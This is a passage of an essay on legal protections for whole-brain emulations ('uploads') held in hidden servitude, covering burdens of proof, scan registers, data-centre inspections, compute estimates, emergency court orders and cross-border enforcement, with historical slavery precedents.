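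Whether to act on a flag depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. After one test there are about ten false alarms for every upload found, so protecting every flagged program makes sense if leaving an upload unprotected is more than about ten times as bad as protecting a chatbot by mistake. An order not to delete a program for a month easily meets this condition, because storage is cheap and deletion may kill someone. An order giving the program Ruth's house does not, because each mistake would take the house from her heirs. The burden of proof should therefore be light for orders that preserve a program and its records, and heavier for orders that could seriously harm other people or are hard to reverse.

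The result also depends on where the programs come from. Suppose the court looks only at a company that scans brains, and 100 of its 200 programs are uploads. The same single test would correctly flag 95 uploads and wrongly flag 10 other programs, so a flagged program would have a 90 per cent chance of being an upload. Evidence of a brain scan can therefore strengthen B's case as much as two more tests.

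### Who should have to prove it

Whoever asks a court for something ordinarily has to prove their case. This rule protects companies from having to disprove every strange claim about their software. B would find it almost impossible to satisfy, because her opponent holds the records and no experiment can show that she is conscious, which human claimants don't have to prove.

In earlier American cases over personal freedom, the outcome could depend on who had the burden of proof. In Hudgins v. Wright (1806), Virginia's highest court ruled that people who looked African had to prove they were free, while people who looked white or Native American were presumed free unless the owner proved otherwise. Jackey Wright and her children had no documents proving their freedom, but they won because they looked Native American. A family that looked African would have remained enslaved on the same evidence.

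In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that society should take proportionate precautions once the evidence shows a realistic possibility, rather than proof, that a being is sentient, meaning that it can have good or bad experiences. He would have panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, decide which precautions are proportionate to the risk. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) takes a similar approach, with graded protections that apply when indicator evidence passes set thresholds.

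B would almost certainly qualify under Birch's approach, and she could get help while scientists were still arguing. As with welfare laws, though, a panel might decide that rest breaks and a ban on painful edits were proportionate and still let the company own her. The approach could also cover many chatbots. Chandaria and colleagues note that wrongly treating AI as conscious could divert resources from people and animals and make it harder to monitor dangerous systems.

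Third, the law could presume that any program derived from a scan of a human brain is a person unless the host proves otherwise. The law similarly presumes that a married woman's husband is the father of her child until someone shows that he is not. B would have to prove only her origin. The company, which has the records, would have to show that the scan was not used or that the model was too crude to matter. It should not be able to rely on damage it had done to her.

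Such a presumption could easily cover too much. A laboratory that simulated one cubic millimetre of donated cortex would be running a program derived from a human scan, and it should not have to defend a freedom suit. As with the exemption from exclusion laws, legislators could go by the program's purpose and limit the presumption to programs built to reproduce a whole brain. A company could also avoid the presumption by losing the scan records. If a company that scans brains can't show where one of its programs came from, the court should presume that the program came from a scan.

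Supporters of integrated information theory would object that the law falsely presumes every upload on an ordinary server to be conscious. They may be right, but no experiment could prove it in court, so the presumption would in practice settle the question of consciousness by legislation. But requiring B to prove that she is conscious would also settle it, in the company's favour.

The presumption works best for claims to freedom from ownership. If it is wrong about B, the company loses a program, whereas a mistake under the ordinary rule would leave her enslaved. Birch's approach is better for the period before anyone knows where a program came from, when the main need is to stop the host from deleting it. B's claim to be Ruth, and so to own Ruth's house and savings, should stay under the ordinary rule, because the heirs have done nothing wrong and B can be free without that property.

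A criminal trial needs a different solution, because prosecutors have to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt and can't rely on a presumption. If they had to prove that the victim of enslavement was conscious, the defence could call an expert on integrated information theory to dispute it in every case, and a conscientious jury might always have to acquit. A criminal statute against hosts should therefore define the victim by her origin, which prosecutors can prove from records.

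## Detecting and ending hidden servitude

A presumption that B is a person doesn't help her until someone outside the company learns that she exists. Human slavery shows how long that can take. Nearly every country bans it, yet on any given day in 2021 some 27.6 million people were in forced labour and another 22 million were in forced marriages. These figures come from *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, which the human rights group Walk Free produces with two UN agencies, the International Labour Organization and the International Organization for Migration. *Modern abolitionist movement needed to free the 50 million enslaved globally* (McKenzie, 2026) still relied on them in July 2026.

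*Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (ILO, Walk Free and IOM, 2025) bases its estimates mainly on interviews with 77,914 people, and its forced labour surveys covered 68 countries. It counts adults who were in forced labour at any time in the previous five years. Surveys are a poor way to find children, victims of commercial sexual exploitation, and people whom governments force to work. The researchers therefore use case files of trafficking victims who received help for the first two groups, and reports by UN bodies, charities and journalists for the third. Gallup, which runs the surveys, leaves out areas too dangerous for its interviewers. Uploads would not appear in any of these sources.

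Governments find few of the human victims. The US State Department's 2023 trafficking report counted about 115,000 victims whom authorities worldwide had identified in the previous year. That is less than 0.5 per cent of the forced labour estimate, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

Inspection works best when inspectors can free people on the spot. Since 1995 Brazil has sent mobile teams of labour inspectors, prosecutors and police to remote ranches and farms, where they have freed more than 60,000 workers. The teams still depend heavily on tips. Officials had already visited Hacienda Brasil Verde, the ranch in the Inter-American Court's 2016 case, several times. In March 2000 two workers escaped and reported what was happening there, and the next inspection found 85 people.

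Disclosure laws rely on companies to look for slavery themselves. Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on slavery in their supply chains. A business may lawfully state that it has done nothing, and the act sets no fine for failing to publish. An independent review in 2019 reported an estimate that about 40 per cent of the businesses covered were not complying. B's client could comply honestly and still miss her, because it would have no reason to list a software subscription as labour.

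### Why an upload is harder to find

Siliadin got out of the Paris flat because she told a neighbour. B has no neighbours to tell and no body that a doctor or police officer might notice, and her servers may be in a different country from both the company and the client. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) compares an upload's dependence to a small child's, except that the upload has an adult's mind and may remain dependent all her life. It quotes Anders Sandberg's warning that uploads could suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying".

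A host could probably copy B within one data centre in seconds, but sending her abroad would take longer. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the information in a human brain's synapses at very roughly a petabyte (a million gigabytes), which would take about five and a half hours to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection. But a host that already keeps a spare copy abroad only has to delete the local one when inspectors arrive. Encryption hides any copies that remain, since honest businesses also encrypt their data and an outsider can't tell one encrypted file from another.

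The worst difficulty is that the company controls every word B sends. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) considers whether simulated people could keep secrets from whoever runs their simulation, even with quantum cryptography. They probably couldn't, because whoever holds the machine can pause it, take information out before it is encrypted, and feed something different back in. B therefore can't smuggle out a coded plea, because the company can read the message before she encodes it and send a cheerful one instead. Some people in the field already worry about this kind of control. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about brain preservation, notes that running on a system under someone else's control may be more frightening to those who believe the upload would really be them.

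### Where monitoring could act

Scanning is the best place to start, because it needs a brain, many microscopes and trained staff, whereas copying needs only storage. Kent also expects scanning to take far more resources than copying. A government could license scanning clinics and require each to keep proof of consent, deposit the scan's fingerprints with an official, and release the scan only to a licensed host. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) would bar the project's staff and their relatives, who might feel pressured to agree, from volunteering. They also want a training period in which volunteers can change their minds, and they ask whether volunteers could withdraw their data later, which donors to the Human Genome Project could not do.

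Licensing can fail if the people who want permission to create uploads gain control of the licensing body, which Chomanski warns they will try to do if that permission brings money or prestige. It can also fail if a single scan leaks from a clinic, because whoever has the scan can keep creating hidden instances from it indefinitely.

A register of scans and instances would help to catch leaks. After Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, planters could still own slaves but not import them, so the colonies began to list every enslaved person, and from 1819 an office in London kept copies of the lists. A slave who was not on the list was evidence of smuggling. A modern register would record each scan, each running instance and its host, and every copy, pause, edit and deletion. Running an unregistered upload would be a crime in itself, so a prosecutor would not have to prove how the host treated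 the upload.

Hosts would fill in the register themselves, which is an obvious weakness. Registration could also strengthen their position, as the British registers did for slave owners. The 1819 act stopped people in Britain from buying or lending against unregistered slaves, which made registration a kind of title, and officials later used the lists to calculate each owner's compensation. A register of uploads should name the host as a custodian and state that an entry is not proof of ownership.

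Inspectors could then visit data centres and compare the register with the electricity bills, storage and network traffic. The visits would need to be unannounced, which the law may not allow. In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police read hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. If inspectors had to wait for a hearing, a host could delete B in the meantime. But the Court also said that an officer who feared tampering could guard the guest register until the hearing, and inspectors could similarly disconnect and seal a server.

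Many hosts would rent computers from cloud providers. Governments could require these providers to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones, as banks do. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents and how much data goes in and out. But to the provider, an upload who writes reports would look much like a chatbot service. A host could also split its business among several providers or buy its own machines.

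Hardware attestation would let an inspector check remotely what a machine is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the machine's chip. When a program starts, the chip computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with that key. This works well for showing that a host runs an approved emulation engine with its safeguards switched on, but badly for finding B on a machine whose host claims to run something else, because a fingerprint identifies only files that the inspector already knows. Someone who physically holds the chip may also be able to steal the key. In October 2025 academic researchers did this to recent Intel and AMD processors with a device that cost less than $1,000.

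Nobody could learn what B wants from these checks. For that, she needs protected contact with an outside advocate, away from the company's machines. The advocate could pick an instance from the register at random, have the company pause her, move her saved state to a neutral server and run her there. If B said she wanted to leave, she would stay on that server until a judge decided. If she was content, she would go back with her memory of the meeting. The company could still edit her before the meeting, or leave the instances most likely to complain off the register.

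Whistleblowers would find some of those. An engineer at the company might notice that the "service" begs not to be restarted. Under American securities law, informants receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money regulators collect in large cases, and a similar reward would suit an offence with so few witnesses. Chomanski thinks a secret project would need enough staff to make secrecy difficult. That seems right for scanning, but a small firm could run a stolen scan with two or three people, who might all believe B is a chatbot.

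### How many chips an upload needs

Carboncopies argues that anyone running emulations for violent ends would stand out through huge power consumption and suspicious hardware purchases, unless they were operating inside one of a few giant data centres. B may well be inside one. Even elsewhere, she would stand out only if her model needed enough detail to require unusual amounts of power and hardware.

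AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates, in arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), for three levels of detail. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses a much lower figure as a rough unit for one brain, and warns that it is not a claim about what would reproduce a mind. The table converts all four figures into numbers of chips that each perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and draw one kilowatt, roughly like Nvidia's B200. The last column assumes that inspectors examine 500 randomly chosen chips in a data centre of 100,000.

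| Estimate | FLOP/s | Chips | Power | Chance that the check hits a chip running her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough unit for one brain | 10¹⁶ | 4 | 4 kW | 2% |
| Simple firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | 400 | 400 kW | 87% |
| Detailed electrical behaviour of cells | 10²² | 4 million | 4 GW | She would not fit |
| Chemistry inside cells | 10²⁵ | 4 billion | 4 TW | She would not fit |

These counts assume that the chips run at full speed, which they seldom do in real simulations. Even on that assumption, an upload whose simulation had to include cellular chemistry would use more electricity than the whole world now generates, so nobody could hide her. An upload who needed four chips would use about as much as a few electric heaters.

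Nobody knows which row is right, but there are reasons to expect the number to fall. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simplest model of a firing neuron takes between 4 and 40 operations per millisecond. For 86 billion neurons, that is at most 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or two chips, not counting synapses. Andregg (2023), in *How much compute is needed to run a human brain emulation?*, suggests that the task may be easier than people assume if a model of the brain's circuits is enough. Kent expects that engineers could considerably reduce the computation a working emulation needs.

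Memory use is a better sign of a hidden upload than processing power. Open Philanthropy notes that operations per second are only one of the resources a task needs, and *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* reports that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does. At 192 gigabytes a chip, a petabyte would fill about 5,200 chips, so even an upload with modest processing needs might occupy a large block of machines. A host could avoid this by compressing the model, or by using cheaper, slower memory and running B slowly.

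The price of computing makes detection harder still. Suppose that one chip costs $3 an hour to rent, more than the entire $2 an hour in the earlier hosting bill, and that a client pays $25 for an hour of B's work. The company makes a profit only if she runs on eight chips or fewer. At 400 chips she would cost $1,200 an hour, and nobody would lease her to write office reports. So, except for uploads with rare and valuable skills, hidden servitude would become profitable at about the point where the random check in the table had a 4 per cent chance of finding the upload.

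Reporting thresholds have the same weakness. A 2023 US order, since revoked, covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A host could have run 99 uploads at 10¹⁸ operations a second each, or 9,999 at 10¹⁶, without reaching that threshold. Monitoring chips is therefore useful while emulations are large and expensive, but as emulations shrink, governments would have to rely more on scanning licences, contact and informants. Very fast uploads are an exception, because running B at 1,000 times human speed would take 1,000 times as many operations a second.

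### Inspecting a mind

Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. They suggest something like child protective services. Chomanski doubts this would work, and cites studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and investigations on children's wellbeing.

Searching B's memory would also be much more intrusive than searching a house for letters and photographs, because it would expose everything she has ever thought about her lawyer, her family and the inspector. An upload who had won her freedom and ran on her own server would be open to the same search, and would have less privacy than any human.

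Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that has full access, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then deletes its memory of the visit. Anyone could read its source code in advance. This might satisfy a company worried about trade secrets. But an inspector able to judge whether B is a prisoner may have to be rather like a person, in which case the government would be erasing a person's memory after every inspection.

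Registers, invoices and power logs would expose an unregistered instance without revealing what she thinks. They can't show whether a registered instance wants to leave, but the advocate can ask her, and she can choose what to disclose. Her wishes are hardest to determine if she has been edited and says that she is happy.

Fingerprints could help even there, because B learns nothing while she is paused. The host could be required to deposit a fingerprint of her state whenever it paused her and another just before it restarted her. A mismatch would expose an edit without revealing her thoughts. Attested hardware or an outside witness would be needed to stop the host from depositing false fingerprints. Experts should read her memory only if she agrees, or if there is evidence of tampering and a judge orders it.

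Chomanski proposes letting uploads hire competing protection agencies, which would watch over their customers because unhappy ones could switch to a competitor. People could sign up before they were scanned. This might work well for free uploads with an income. B has no income and can't switch agencies, so she would need one that somebody else paid and that the company could not refuse.

### Eckersley and Sandberg on secure computers

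Most of these proposals assume that computers can keep intruders out. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, are concerned more with catastrophe and war than with servitude, but they think the danger of emulation as a whole depends on this security. They conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal.

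They apply the same reasoning to openness. Publishing the technology makes it safer if the computers that run emulations can be made secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour open research and free software.

Good security stops thieves from copying B, but it also helps the company keep out anyone trying to free her. Free software would let her move to any host without a licence for the company's engine, but it would also let anyone with a stolen scan run it in private. Free software seems better for her if governments tightly control scans, because a kidnapper can't use the engine without one.

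Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it arrived early, because slower chips would make its effects more gradual. An early arrival would help inspectors too, because the first uploads would need large, conspicuous installations. Governments would have some years to build a register before anyone could run a person on a few rented chips.

### Getting B out

Suppose B contacts the advocate on a Friday afternoon and the court opens on Monday. If the company runs B at 1,000 times human speed, each day of delay lasts about 2.7 years for her, and the two days of the weekend last about five and a half. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example of how slowly institutions move even in an emergency: American regulators met to consider a covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because they had to publish 15 days' notice of the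 meeting. For B, that notice period would last about 41 years.

The emergency order should therefore deal with speed first. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that Sandberg has raised the possibility of a right to run in real time. A judge could order the company to slow B down to human speed, so that she experiences only one day for each day of delay. If she were paused instead, she would experience none of the delay, but the world would have changed by the time she woke. She should choose between the two if anyone can ask her. Otherwise, a short pause is probably the least bad option, provided that someone independent holds her saved state and the order sets a date for restarting her.

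The same order should forbid the company to delete, edit or copy any instance, and should take effect before the company hears of it. English judges already allow a claimant's lawyers to enter premises without warning to secure evidence that the other side might destroy. A ban on deletion works only if the company fears punishment, and punishing it later would not bring B back, so the court's expert should take a sealed backup within the first hour and leave it switched off unless the company destroys the original.

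B may be unable to sign anything, so a next friend would have to sue for all this on her behalf. American federal courts expect a next friend to explain why the prisoner can't appear for herself and to be truly dedicated to her interests, and some also look for an existing relationship. B may know nobody outside the company except Ruth's family, who might want the house. A statute could give the job to a public advocate. For emulated animals, Chomanski suggests letting any outsider sue and keep part of the damages. He concedes that such people would profit from abuse. An upload able to choose her own representative should not have to depend on them.

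If B wins, the company must transfer her complete state to a host she has chosen. The new host would start her, and she would confirm that nothing was missing. The company may also hold older saves of her, and may have used them to start unregistered instances. No search can prove that it has kept nothing, so the court could order it to surrender every copy, make a director swear that none remains, and allow surprise inspections for several years. Keeping a copy should be a serious continuing offence, with a reward for any employee who reports it. Copies should be surrendered rather than deleted, because some may be all that remains of a person.

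Freed uploads also need somewhere to run. Hosts could pay a levy for each instance into a fund that would cover basic running costs when a court freed an upload or a host went bankrupt. British tour companies pay £2.50 per passenger into a similar scheme, which brings travellers home if their operator collapses. At $2 an hour each, running 1,000 freed uploads would cost about $17.5 million a year. If each one needed 400 chips, the bill would be over $10 billion, and a government might have to offer slow running or storage until prices fell.

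Compensation depends on whether the court counts the hours an upload experienced or the hours that passed on the clock. An upload who works 14 hours a day by her own reckoning, at 1,000 times human speed, lives a thousand years and works 5.1 million hours in one calendar year. At the federal minimum wage of $7.25, the company owes her about $37 million. If the court counted only clock hours, the company would owe about $37,000, and employers could avoid paying for most of the work by speeding up their workers. A statute should base wages and damages on the time the upload experienced.

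The client may also have to pay damages. American law lets a victim sue anyone who knowingly benefited from taking part in a venture and knew, or should have known, that it used forced labour. This civil liability reaches further than the criminal offence described earlier, and it gives clients a reason to ask how a remarkably human service is produced. Prosecutors should charge the executives who gave the orders as well as the company, since a small host can dissolve and reopen under another name.

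### When the host is abroad

The company could avoid most of this by moving its servers to a country that has no law on uploads. Under universal jurisdiction, any state may try certain grave crimes wherever they happened, and enslavement can be one of them. To count as a crime against humanity, it must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. Three instances on a company's servers would hardly qualify, though a million might. Many countries also require the accused to be present. The United States has a more practical law, which since 2008 has allowed its courts to try forced labour committed abroad if the suspect is an American citizen or permanent resident, or is found in the country.

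Extradition is less promising because most treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. If the host's country regards B as software, running her is not a crime there, and its government would refuse to hand anybody over.

Import bans put pressure on the buyer instead. The US Tariff Act of 1930 bars goods made with forced labour, and since 2022 customs officers have presumed that anything from China's Xinjiang region falls under the ban unless the importer proves otherwise. A European Union ban takes effect in December 2027. Both were designed for goods that pass through a port, such as cotton and solar panels, whereas B's reports arrive by email. In a 2015 case about digital dental models sent from Pakistan, a US federal appeals court held that "articles" in another section of the Tariff Act meant physical objects, not digital files. Legislators would have to extend the bans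 to digital services, and could apply a presumption like the Xinjiang one to hosts in countries that refuse inspections. Enforcement could go through banks and payment firms, which the company needs in order to get paid and which would be easier to supervise than the internet.

Suppose B escapes to a server in a country that recognises uploads as persons. The company's home country may call this theft and demand her return. Something similar happened in 1841, when enslaved people seized the American ship *Creole* on its way from Virginia to New Orleans and sailed to Nassau, in the British Bahamas. Britain had abolished slavery there, and its officials let them go free despite American protests. They stayed free, but in 1855 an arbitrator ordered Britain to pay the owners $110,330, treating the people as lost cargo.

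Countries could settle the matter in advance by treaty. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provides that a slave who takes refuge on any ship is free, whatever its flag. A similar rule could free any upload who reached a server in a member state and bar her former host from claiming compensation for her value, though it wouldn't help uploads who couldn't escape.

For them the better precedent is the treaties that Britain made with Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands from 1817. Each side let the other's navy search its merchant ships for slaves, and courts with judges from both countries decided what to do with captured ships. These courts freed nearly 80,000 people. Joint inspectors could visit data centres in the same way, but only in countries that agreed to let them in. Countries that make advanced chips could refuse to sell them to states that did not agree. This would put pressure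 on governments that wanted a large computing industry, but it would have little effect on a host that needed only four chips.
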